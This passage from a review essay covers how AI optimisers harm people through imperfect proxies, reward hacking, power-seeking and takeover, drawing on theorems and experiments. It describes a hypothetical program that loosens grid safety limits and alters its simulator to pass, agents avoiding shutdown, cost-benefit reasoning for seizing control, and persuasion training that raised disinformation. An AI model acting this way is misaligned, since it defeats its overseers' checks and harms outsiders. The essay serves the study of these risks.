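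A floor high enough to protect the principal may be too low to protect outsiders, because they may receive only part of what the optimiser produces. Suppose that in the two-attribute case a is a firm's output, and outsiders receive a share s of its value but bear the whole of any fall in b. Their welfare is then s × a + b. With a floor of −0.1, a rises by 1.09 and b falls by 0.59, so outsiders gain only if their share is above about 54%. With a floor of −10, a rises by 1.69 and b falls by 10.49, so outsiders lose whatever their share.

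### Holding things fixed and changing the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two ways to avoid the harm. One is to make the robot leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any rise in a suitable proxy then raises welfare, because nothing else changes. This can prevent improvement if resources are already in full use. In the two-attribute case, holding b at 0.49 leaves no room for a to rise, so welfare stays at −0.51. If b started at 0 instead, some resources would be unused, and the robot could raise a from −1 to 0 without changing b. This method is difficult in practice because the robot must avoid disturbing many things that nobody has specified.

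The alternative is to keep changing the proxy. At regular intervals, the principal looks at the world and either gives the robot a new objective or switches it off. If the robot might wipe out b for a tiny gain in a, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot lowers an omitted attribute only as far as needed to raise the proxy. The principal should then choose the attributes that currently add most to welfare per unit of resource. In the two-attribute case, the principal tells the robot to raise a and stops it when a reaches 0.

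Welfare improves at every step, provided the robot moves slowly relative to how often it is checked. Wiener worried about fast machines for the same reason. The robot must also leave the principal free to change the robot's objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that combining both methods leads to the best possible state, at least in their model. Outsiders also need somebody willing to correct the objective on their behalf, and an owner who profits from their losses has little reason to do so.

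### Proxies that nobody can game

An incomplete list of attributes is only one reason for a proxy to fail. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the remark behind Goodhart's law in 1975, when writing about monetary policy. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted the failures it covers into four kinds:

- Choosing the highest scores also selects for luck (*regressional* Goodhart). The best exam result in a school probably overstates that pupil's ability.
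- A relationship that holds in the usual range breaks down outside it (*extremal* Goodhart). Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person in the world may have trouble walking.
- Somebody raises the measure in a way that does not affect the goal (*causal* Goodhart). Holding a thermometer over a candle doesn't warm the room.
- Somebody with other aims manipulates the measure (*adversarial* Goodhart). Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, mention universities that rejected their most qualified applicants in order to look more selective.

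Skalse and colleagues asked whether any proxy is immune to such failures. They call a proxy and a true objective *hackable* if one way of behaving can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true objective. Otherwise, raising the proxy score can never lower the true score.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner.

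This safety disappears if the robot can also choose the probability of cleaning each room. Suppose that under one plan, the robot cleans the attic with a probability of 60% and does nothing else, which scores 0.6 on both measures. Under another, it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with a probability of 50%. This plan is worth 1.5 to the owner but scores only 0.5 on the proxy, so the worse plan scores higher on the proxy.

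Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds generally. If the robot can take actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviour exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two gives all behaviour the same score. Both scores are weighted sums of how often the robot does each thing. Unless the weights are in the same proportions, some small change in behaviour will raise one sum and lower the other. The result still holds if we consider only behaviour that scores close to the maximum on the proxy.

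They also found an exception. If the robot has only a finite list of possible behaviours, there is always some useful proxy that is simpler or finer than the true objective and still unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding the condition that the behaviours must differ in more than one dimension. With only two behaviours, for example, a proxy that prefers one of them either agrees with the owner's preference or reverses it. The 2026 paper also contains a similar impossibility result for optimisers that plan with a mistaken picture of the world. For these optimisers, a finite list of behaviours does not guarantee safety.

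These theorems are about what could go wrong. A proxy counts as hackable even if the optimiser would never come across the behaviour that makes it so. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, yet the possibility is enough to make its proxy hackable. They accept that their definition may be too strict.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) proposed a definition of hacking closer to what people fear. They start with a proxy that tracks the true objective under some reference behaviour, such as the system's behaviour before optimisation. The proxy is hackable if maximising it gives a worse true result than the reference behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a proxy repaired with feedback can avoid hacking in this sense. Even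 a very imperfect proxy may therefore leave its principal no worse off, as long as somebody keeps correcting it.

### How large the errors can be

The effect of maximising a proxy depends on the distribution of its errors too. Suppose a proxy equals true value plus an error, and an optimiser picks whatever scores highest. If value and error are unrelated and follow bell curves of equal width, about half of any high score comes from true value, so picking higher scores always gives higher value on average. But if typing mistakes add 1,000 points to one exam paper in a thousand, the highest scorers will be the pupils whose papers had the mistake, and their average ability will be much the same as everyone else's.

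A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied heavy-tailed errors in the training of chatbots. Developers commonly train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the chatbot to score highly on the reward model, while penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour.

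Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty may not help if the errors are heavy-tailed. To raise its average score by 10, a chatbot could give answers with an error of 1,000 about 1% of the time, or an error of a million about 0.001% of the time. The larger the errors, the less its overall behaviour has to change, so its score can rise without limit while its answers are no more useful than before. But if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true value, true value also rises without limit as developers relax the penalty.

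Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of texts and with a search for unusually high scores. The results were consistent with light tails. But earlier experiments had shown that too much optimisation can make answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors and true value are related. For example, if large errors occur only among mediocre answers, the highest scores will mostly go to mediocre answers, even with light tails.

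Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that error and goal are unrelated. They distinguish four outcomes as an optimiser pushes the score towards its maximum:

| Outcome | What happens to the true goal |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | It reaches its maximum, and the score remains informative |
| Benign | It reaches its maximum, although the score becomes uninformative |
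| Weak | It stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | It falls to its minimum |

The result that Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic counts as only weak in this table, because the optimiser wastes its effort but leaves the principal no worse off than before. Net harm requires something closer to the strong version.

For bell curves, Majka and El-Mhamdi found that the expected goal changes, for each extra point of score, by about

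(g + c) / (g + e + 2c),

where g is the variance of the goal (a measure of how widely it varies), e is the variance of the error, and c is the covariance, which is negative if large errors tend to go with low values of the goal. They proved that the goal keeps rising as long as it varies more than the error. If g is 4, e is 1 and c is −1.5, each extra point of score brings 1.25 points of the goal. If we swap the two variances and keep the same covariance, the formula gives −0.25, so pushing up the score makes things steadily worse. A negative relationship between error and goal is therefore dangerous when the error is the larger of the two.

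They also constructed a heavy-tailed example in which large errors coincide with low values of the goal, so maximising the score drives the goal to its minimum. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) similarly describes how heavier-tailed errors can turn optimisation from useless to harmful.

In the two-attribute case of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the score is a and the true welfare is a + b, so the error (score minus welfare) is −b. The robot raises its score by taking from b, so its own actions increase the error. An analysis that assumes errors are unrelated to the goal leaves out this kind of harm.

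### How much a safe objective must specify

If omissions are the problem, an obvious response is to write a better objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) tries to calculate how much information a safe objective would need. It considers objectives that score only outcomes, not how the optimiser brings them about.

Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. An untrained humanoid robot that moves its joints at random will fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen objective might rearrange the world into something nobody can live in. Marklund and colleagues count performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the performance of these two robots. In their model, the danger comes from competence, because an incompetent robot cannot change much of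 the world.

They proved that, under certain assumptions, a fixed objective that keeps a fully capable optimiser above the threshold must contain at least D/p bits of information about what people want. D is larger when acceptable outcomes are rarer. The quantity p is the highest chance that a capable optimiser could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If p is small, the designer cannot know in advance which good outcomes will be possible, so the objective must identify a great many of them as alternatives.

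Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and maximising a random objective gives a result close to zero, making the corresponding term in the formula 0.001. D is then about 4. If p is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which would fit easily on a phone. Marklund and colleagues expect real requirements to be far larger. For a program that maintains a company's software, they guess that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem's practical importance depends on such guesses.

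The basic theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good or bad doesn't help predict whether any other is, which Marklund and colleagues acknowledge is a limitation. Human values have more structure than this. For example, someone who knows that you don't want arsenic in your tea can guess that you don't want cyanide in it either. Marklund and colleagues extended the theorem to groups of similar outcomes, where an optimiser can generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. They argue that the number of groups would still be very large, but leave more realistic kinds of generalisation for later work.

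Another theorem in the same paper, called Goldilocks' Law, is much more favourable to optimisers. However little information a designer can give, some proxy, optimised to some limited degree, does better than the harmless starting point. The main condition is that, among behaviours that look equally good beforehand, some turn out better than others. The two-attribute case follows the same pattern, since a robot too weak to push a beyond 0 would only do good. Designers can limit a program's optimisation by stopping its training early or by keeping its behaviour close to that of an earlier version.

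Marklund and colleagues give the example of a program without such limits that manages the software of an electricity grid. Its objective is to reduce the number of power cuts and pass regular safety simulations. Most cuts happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading is too high, so the program loosens the safety limits. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Together, these changes could cause a catastrophic blackout. An engineer who foresaw either trick could forbid it, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

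Their main theorem applies only to objectives that stay fixed while the optimiser learns about the world. They regard it as an open question when continually updating the objective would prevent catastrophe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result gives some reason for hope, but only if the optimiser works slowly enough for people to keep updating its objective.

### Is human value fragile?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the broader claim that human value is fragile, meaning that a future that lacks just one important ingredient could be worth almost nothing. Without boredom, for example, people might repeat one perfect experience forever. A future without consciousness might contain flourishing machines but nobody to enjoy anything.

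In terms of the earlier model, this resembles a claim that some attributes are multiplied together rather than added. Suppose a + b can be at most 10 and neither can fall below zero. A robot that maximises a moves the world from a = 2 and b = 8 to a = 10 and b = 0. Welfare stays at 10 if it is a + b, but falls from 16 to 0 if it is a × b. When value is fragile in this way, preventing attributes from falling below zero is not enough to prevent disaster.

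The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this claim in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He thinks the best formal argument for it is extremal Goodhart, the idea that two sets of values may agree about familiar situations but disagree about extreme ones. A powerful optimiser searches a far larger range of possibilities than people have ever experienced, so the option it ranks highest may be no better, by our standards, than one chosen at random. Carlsmith does not consider this argument airtight, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the values diverge. He also cites Katja Grace's objection that Yudkowsky's examples involve rather specific changes, such as leaving out consciousness altogether, which is not typical of a value system that is slightly wrong.

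Carlsmith's main reply is that the argument would count against human values too. If small differences in values are fatal, most people are paperclip maximisers from each other's point of view. Some of his friends would be content with repeating the best experience endlessly, or with a pleasant life inside a simulation. By Yudkowsky's standard, they would destroy nearly everything of value if they had enough power. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. They agree about most everyday questions, but at the extreme one group would fill the universe with bliss and the other might prefer it empty.

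A defender of fragility could answer that people would agree if they reflected long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Another answer is that many human desires are bounded, so somebody with plenty of money and status may care more about other people's welfare than about getting more of either. Carlsmith asks why designers couldn't then give an AI bounded desires as well.

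One could also accept the conclusion and trust nobody else with unlimited power. Carlsmith notes that this has absurd consequences, since even one's own values may change slightly after reading a book or falling in love. He thinks many people would do much better than a paperclip maximiser, even with that much power. If so, he suggests, understanding why small differences between people are not fatal may help us judge which differences between people and AI systems would be fatal.

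## Arguments that maximisers take resources and power from others

A maximiser with a bad objective can do little harm if it has little power. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that almost any capable machine with a goal would try to get more. Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the best-known statement of instrumental convergence. He argued that, whatever a superintelligence ultimately wanted, it would probably have reasons to survive, keep its goals, improve its mind and technology, and acquire resources. Applied to harm, the argument has three premises:

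- With more resources, an optimiser can achieve more of almost any unbounded objective.
- Resources are finite.
- Other people own or need many of them.

If so, the optimiser has a reason to take resources from other people.

The premises are plausible. Bales and colleagues imagine an AI system whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers, and since there is always another theorem to prove, it could always use more money. Goals that look compatible can also conflict when resources are scarce. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) describes one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes would satisfy both, but if there isn't enough energy for all the painting and cutting, they will compete for it.

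However, an optimiser with a reason to take resources from others may still do better by not trying. Suppose it can achieve V peacefully or W by seizing control, an attempt succeeds with probability p, and a failed attempt leaves it with nothing. The attempt is worthwhile only if p × W is greater than V. A machine that could make a million paperclips peacefully, or a trillion if it controlled the world, would try if its chance of success were better than one in a million. If it could peacefully get 90% of what it could get by force, it would need more than a 90% chance of success. Much of the disagreement about instrumental convergence is about how much more real systems could get by force than peacefully.

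### What the theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) puts part of the argument into mathematics. A robot that must choose between two doors illustrates the idea. The left door leads to a single room, where it will stay forever. The right door leads to a hall with three more rooms, and the robot can settle in any of them. Each room gives a different reward, and we don't know which is highest. The best room is equally likely to be any of the four, so the right door is the better choice in three quarters of cases, whatever the sizes of the rewards.

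Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as the reward an agent can expect to achieve from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have. If each reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the single room has a power of 1/2 and the hall has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such rewards. A switched-off machine is like the robot in the single room, since it has nowhere else to go. For most reward functions, an ideal maximiser would therefore avoid being switched off.

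More power does not always make an option better. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains an example in which one position has a power of 3/4 and another has 2/3, but the weaker position is the better choice for two thirds of random reward functions. The stronger position gives access to three places, but two of them take longer to reach from there. The weaker position leads directly to those two, and one of them is the agent's favourite of the three in two thirds of cases.

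These results concern what is best for the agent and do not show that anyone else loses. The robot is the only agent in the example with the doors, and the three rooms could be harmless places such as a library, a garden and a workshop. Turner and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but did not prove it.

Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even if power would help with many goals, it doesn't follow that most agents will pursue it, let alone far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him with many of his goals, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

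Thorstad also shows that the theorem depends on how we count states. Suppose we replace the robot's off switch with Dreamland, a large, inescapable network of states in which the robot counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Thorstad has some sympathy with the objection that a sophisticated agent would regard all these states as much the same. But this objection also undermines the original argument, which relied on counting states regardless of how similar they were.

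### When more power is attractive

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a more modest version of the thesis. He treats an agent's power as the range of gambles over final outcomes it can bring about, then asks how a maximiser with a randomly generated utility function would choose between two positions.

| What the more powerful position offers | Chance that a random maximiser chooses it |
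|---|---|
| All the gambles the other position offers, and others besides | More than half |
| All of those gambles, with room to shift the odds in every direction | Certain |
| Equivalents of all those gambles with some outcomes swapped, and others besides | At least half |
| The same equivalents, with room to shift the odds in every direction | More than half |

Survival usually fits the first row, because a living agent can get whatever it would have got by dying if it does nothing. Money or computing power may fit the second row if it helps with every goal. But in most real choices, each option rules out something that the other allows.

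Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random maximisers prefer, unless we know more about how their goals arise. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and two positions. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others with a sixth. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the others equally will prefer the first position, where it can rule that outcome out. An agent that values only one outcome will prefer the second, where it can give that outcome a chance of a half instead of a third.

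This difficulty disappears when an agent can gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No maximiser can do better than that, and nearly absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more informative about a machine with a good chance of dominating the world than about one with many strong rivals, since pursuing power would involve risks and sacrifices for the latter.

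Someone can have even absolute power without making anyone else worse off. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all like the same toppings, but are so meek that they would go along with any suggestion. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes a source of conflict when people want different things and refuse to defer to one another. Tarsney leaves for later work the question of when an agent that seeks power would also benefit from disempowering others.

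### Whether we can treat goals as random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligence, Sia, has randomly chosen desires. In his model, we cannot infer how much she likes one possible world from how much she likes another. He found that, in a single decision, she is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions. Having resources might help her, but that does not make it rational to pursue them. For example, if she wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay her.

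Gallow did find that Sia is somewhat more likely to preserve her desires, to leave herself more choices later and to choose actions that leave less to chance. Suppose she can keep her desires and choose *a*, keep them and choose *b*, or change them in a way that will make her choose *a*. If each result is equally likely to be her favourite, the chance that she keeps her desires is two in three.

Even the bias towards keeping desires is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality requires an agent to pursue only the goals it has, so an agent that has dropped a goal is not irrational to stop pursuing it. Häggström's argument suggests the reply that the agent decides whether to drop a goal while it still has that goal. It is also doubtful that an AI system would seek to improve itself. Bales and colleagues report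 an argument by the legal scholar Peter Salib that an AI system may see improvement as a risk if it can't control the goals of its improved successor.

A bias towards having more choices can favour a dangerous option over a safe one. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Other things being equal, Sia is more likely to play, because far more of the possible plans begin with playing than with the safe option. Gallow also warns that "more likely" does not mean "likely". People asked to name a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either.

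Defenders of instrumental convergence can reply that Gallow should count plans instead of comparing individual actions. If 90 of Sia's 100 possible plans begin with making money, and each plan is equally likely to be her favourite, there is a 90% chance that she will start by making money. Replying to comments on a draft, Gallow accepted that the number of plans favours early actions that lead to more choices. But he added that such plans also leave more to chance, which counts against them, and that he had no idea which effect would be stronger.

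Critics also object to how Gallow randomly samples Sia's desires. An agent that loves a world with a billion paperclips will probably also like one with a billion and one, so its desires about similar worlds are not independent. Gallow asked such critics which probability distribution they would use instead. Thorstad objects to using reshuffled goals to predict behaviour at all. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swapped the two numbers, he would rob her. If we added blackmail and murder to the list, most ways of shuffling his values would favour a crime, but that doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. Goertzel similarly argued that the safety of AI systems depends on the goals they actually have.

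In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to take training into account. They considered all the goals consistent with the rewards a system received in training, and assumed that it would learn one of them. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the system would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Thorstad's objection still applies unless training does very little to constrain a system's goals in new situations.

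Thorstad thinks that language models already understand instructions too well for some of the classic disaster scenarios to happen. In one, from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a machine told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everybody tumours to test treatments on. Thorstad gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the same goal and asked whether it would do this. It refused, on the grounds that doing so would cause unnecessary harm. But the answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a system will act, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Tarsney does not claim that real systems will have random goals, and he allows that their values may make them uninterested in power.

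### The cost of taking over

Grace thinks that most goals give an agent little practical reason to seize the world. For example, she wants a good romance, and controlling the universe might help with that if it took no effort or resources. But it would be extremely difficult and take vast resources, so trying would be a very bad way to find a partner. An AI system might find it easier than a person would, but nobody has shown that it would be easy enough to be the best strategy for most goals. An agent has even less reason to try when its goal has a deadline. Someone who wants to win a timed game of chess should not spend the game gathering resources to become a better player.

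Grace responds to the claim that maximising leads to a violent takeover by imagining AI systems that try to maximise Amazon's market share, more or less within the law. In her scenario, people buy a great deal from Amazon, perhaps too much, but killing everyone never looks like the best way to sell more. The scenario still allows some harm to others, since customers might waste money and rivals might go bankrupt. She also notes that reasoning about corporations in a similar way to the takeover argument would predict a catastrophe we have not seen.

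Her point is strongest for goals that an agent can largely achieve without taking over. For an unbounded objective such as paperclips, the gain from control may be so large that even a small chance of success is worth taking. Some people also argue that the costs of acquiring power would be much lower for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says Sia's costs would be low is assuming something about her desires.

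AI systems might also gain power without spending resources on a takeover. Bales and colleagues point out that software is easy to copy, so a large population of cooperating systems could become powerful even if no single system was. People might also hand over power because the systems are useful. For example, a military might let AI control its drones.

### When trade beats seizure

An optimiser that needs something from other people can often buy it. By the principle of *comparative advantage*, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour, an AI system can produce 100 designs or carry out 50 repairs, while a person can produce 1 design or carry out 2 repairs. The AI system gives up 2 designs for each repair it carries out, while the person gives up only half a design. If they trade one design for one repair, the person can get 2 designs for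 an hour's work instead of 1. The AI system gets 2 repairs by giving up 2 designs instead of 4, so it gains 2 designs.

This shows only that trade is better than having nothing to do with each other. Suppose that the person's land and energy could run another computer that produces 5 designs an hour. If the AI system seized them, it would gain those 5 designs an hour but lose the 2 it gets from trade, a net gain of 3 an hour before counting any losses from a fight. If it lost 30,000 designs in the fight, it would need 10,000 hours, or just over a year, to make them up. A system that planned only a week ahead would prefer to trade, but one that cared about the next ten years would prefer to fight. Patience therefore makes seizure more attractive here, unlike in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the victim can retaliate.

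In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that the law could make trade more attractive. At present an AI system can't own property or enforce a contract, and people can switch it off or retrain it. If its goals conflict with theirs, each side may do best by attacking first, as in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to hold property, make contracts and sue. Both sides could then benefit from many small exchanges, and they would lose all future exchanges if they went to war.

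Grace observes that an AI system has less chance to accumulate power if the income from its work goes to its human owners. Property rights would give the system a reason to keep the peace, but they would also let it build up wealth, which might eventually make fighting easier. People who depend on the courts to protect their property also need those courts to remain stronger than the AI systems.

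Yudkowsky criticised the appeal to trade in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He argued that comparative advantage did not save horses from the glue factory once people had cars, because the work a horse could still do was worth less than its upkeep. He also rejected the hope that a superintelligence would spare the Earth because it receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light. He noted that somebody with $170 billion does not give $77 to everyone who wants it, although that is about the same share.

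An AI system that cared even slightly about people might leave them their sunlight, since it would give up so little by doing so. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on the system having almost no such concern and being strong enough to take what it wants with little loss to itself. In the earlier example, trade is still the better choice if the AI system would lose more than 3 designs an hour to resistance for as long as it holds the land. Weaker parties are safest when anyone who robbed them would lose a lot, either because they can resist or because others will defend them.

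### Objectives with a limit

If unbounded objectives create the incentive to take everything, one remedy is to give the optimiser a target it can reach. Suppose a machine is built to make at least a million paperclips and gains nothing from making more. Ordinary production gives it a 99.9% chance of reaching the target, so even complete control of the world could add only 0.1 percentage points. If a failed takeover would leave it with no paperclips, an attempt would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above 99.9%. For the machine with the same peaceful option but no limit, which could make a trillion paperclips if it took over, a one-in-a-million chance of success was enough.

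The limit does not remove the incentive entirely. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom pointed out that a machine with a fixed target could never be completely certain that it had succeeded, because it might have miscounted or its memory might be faulty. It could therefore keep using resources to check the paperclips for even a tiny gain in confidence, and it would do so if taking those resources had no downside for it. A bounded agent of this kind still maximises its probability of success. The limit also helps little if the target is too high for the machine to reach peacefully.

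Another possibility is an agent that stops looking once it finds an option that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon called this *satisficing* in the 1950s. A satisficer that would accept a 99% chance of making a million paperclips has no reason to check them endlessly. But it also has no reason to avoid an extreme plan such as taking over the world, which might also be good enough. It chooses the first adequate plan it considers, which might even be to build a maximiser to do the job.

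In *Quantilizers* (2016), the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a way to make extreme plans unlikely. Her *quantiliser* starts with a probability distribution over ordinary plans, such as those a human worker might follow. It ranks them by how well they should achieve its objective, then chooses at random from the best 1%, say, in proportion to how common they are. If there are 10,000 equally common plans, it picks one of the top 100, so the chance of each of those rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. With a 1% cutoff, no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was.

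This gives a guarantee about harm, even if nobody has told the quantiliser what counts as harm. For any cost that cannot be negative,

expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of ordinary behaviour,

where q is the fraction of actions from which it chooses. With q at 1%, the expected cost is at most 100 times the ordinary one. If one ordinary plan in a million leads to disaster, the quantiliser's risk is at most 1 in 10,000. A maximiser offers no such protection, because it will choose the disastrous plan for certain if that plan has the highest score.

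The guarantee is much weaker when ordinary behaviour is already harmful. If a typical way of running a factory does 30 worth of damage per unit, a quantiliser with q at 1% could do an expected 3,000 per unit and remain within the guarantee. Raising q to 50% would lower the limit to 60, but would also bring the system's performance down closer to an ordinary manager's.

Repeated choices also weaken a quantiliser's guarantee. A quantiliser that makes ten separate choices, each from the top 1%, could make a particular sequence of actions up to 100¹⁰ times as likely as it was in the original distribution. It can therefore assemble a dangerous plan from steps that each look fairly normal. Choosing a whole plan at once keeps the original guarantee, but the designers then need a reliable distribution of ordinary long-term plans.

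## Laboratory experiments with AI systems trained or told to maximise a score

In a laboratory, researchers can choose the score that a program maximises and observe the effects on whatever the score leaves out. They can also rerun the same program with a different score, which nobody can do with a real company. But the victims are nearly always simulated, so these experiments are better evidence of how optimisers behave than of how much suffering they cause.

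### Damage on the way to a goal

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) is a set of puzzles on a grid where patterns of cells grow, move and die by fixed rules. A program earns points for tasks such as building patterns in marked places. The other patterns on the grid don't affect the score, and programs trained to maximise it often wrecked them.

One remedy is to penalise the program for every difference from the starting grid. But patterns also change by themselves, so this would give the program a reason to prevent changes it had nothing to do with. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) instead penalised actions that changed what the program could achieve later. They gave it a second, randomly generated goal and scored each action as

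points − λ × |Q(action) − Q(doing nothing)|,

where Q measures how well the program could pursue the random goal afterwards, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose that wrecking a pattern earns 2 points and lowers Q from 10 to 4. If λ is 0.1, the action still scores 1.4. If λ is 0.5, it scores −1, and the program leaves the pattern alone. In SafeLife, programs trained this way completed their tasks and avoided many of the side effects.

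This penalty protects something only if damaging it would change the program's own options. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds the future welfare of other agents to the program's reward. Roland Pihlakas's *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (2024) presents eight newer test environments, including some where agents can exhaust a shared resource.

*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) presents MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text adventure games in which a player chooses from a list of actions and earns points for achievements. The victims are characters in the stories, and a language model labelled the scenes for harms such as deception and violence. Programs trained only to earn points behaved worse than a program that chose at random. This comparison matters because the games offer many chances to do harm, so even a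 random player does some.

Language models that the researchers had reminded to behave morally did less harm but usually scored fewer points. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports steering agents after training, using separate programs that recognise harmful choices. The trade-off between points and good behaviour in these games therefore depends partly on what else the designers build into the agents.

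### How far to push a proxy

Theorems show that maximising a proxy can help at first and do damage later. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this turning point in chatbots. Asking people to judge millions of answers would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimised chatbots to score highly on the smaller models.

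The chatbots' true score, as judged by the large model, rose and then fell. One way to optimise a chatbot is to have it write n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. For this method, the change in true score was close to

d × (α − β × d),

where d measures how far the chatbot's behaviour has moved from where it began, and α and β depend on the quality of the proxy. The true score is highest when d is α/(2β) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance.

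If α is 2 and β is 0.5, the best distance is 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. The chatbot would have to choose from more than 24 million to end up worse than at the start. Training by trial and error has no such practical limit, since a chatbot can keep moving further from its original behaviour for as long as the training continues. Larger reward models with more data could withstand more optimisation.

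*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) showed that a broad class of methods for choosing among a chatbot's answers can produce the same rise and fall, and proposed a way to find when to stop. In these experiments, the chatbot fails the people it is supposed to please, whereas a chatbot that sells things can serve its owner well by misleading someone else.

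### Winning customers, votes and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, speeches for real political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Their instructions were to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

A model wrote two versions of a message about each product, candidate or story. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, then played 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and each character chose the version they preferred. El and Zou trained the model in two ways. In *rejection fine-tuning*, they trained it to imitate the version that most characters chose. In *text feedback*, they also trained it to predict what the characters would say about both versions. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, then judged messages about 1,024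 new items for each task.

| Harmful content | Model | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
| Misrepresentation in sales | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Populism in speeches | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
| Populism in speeches | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
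| Disinformation in speeches | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
| Disinformation in speeches | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Unsafe encouragement in posts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| Unsafe encouragement in posts | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |
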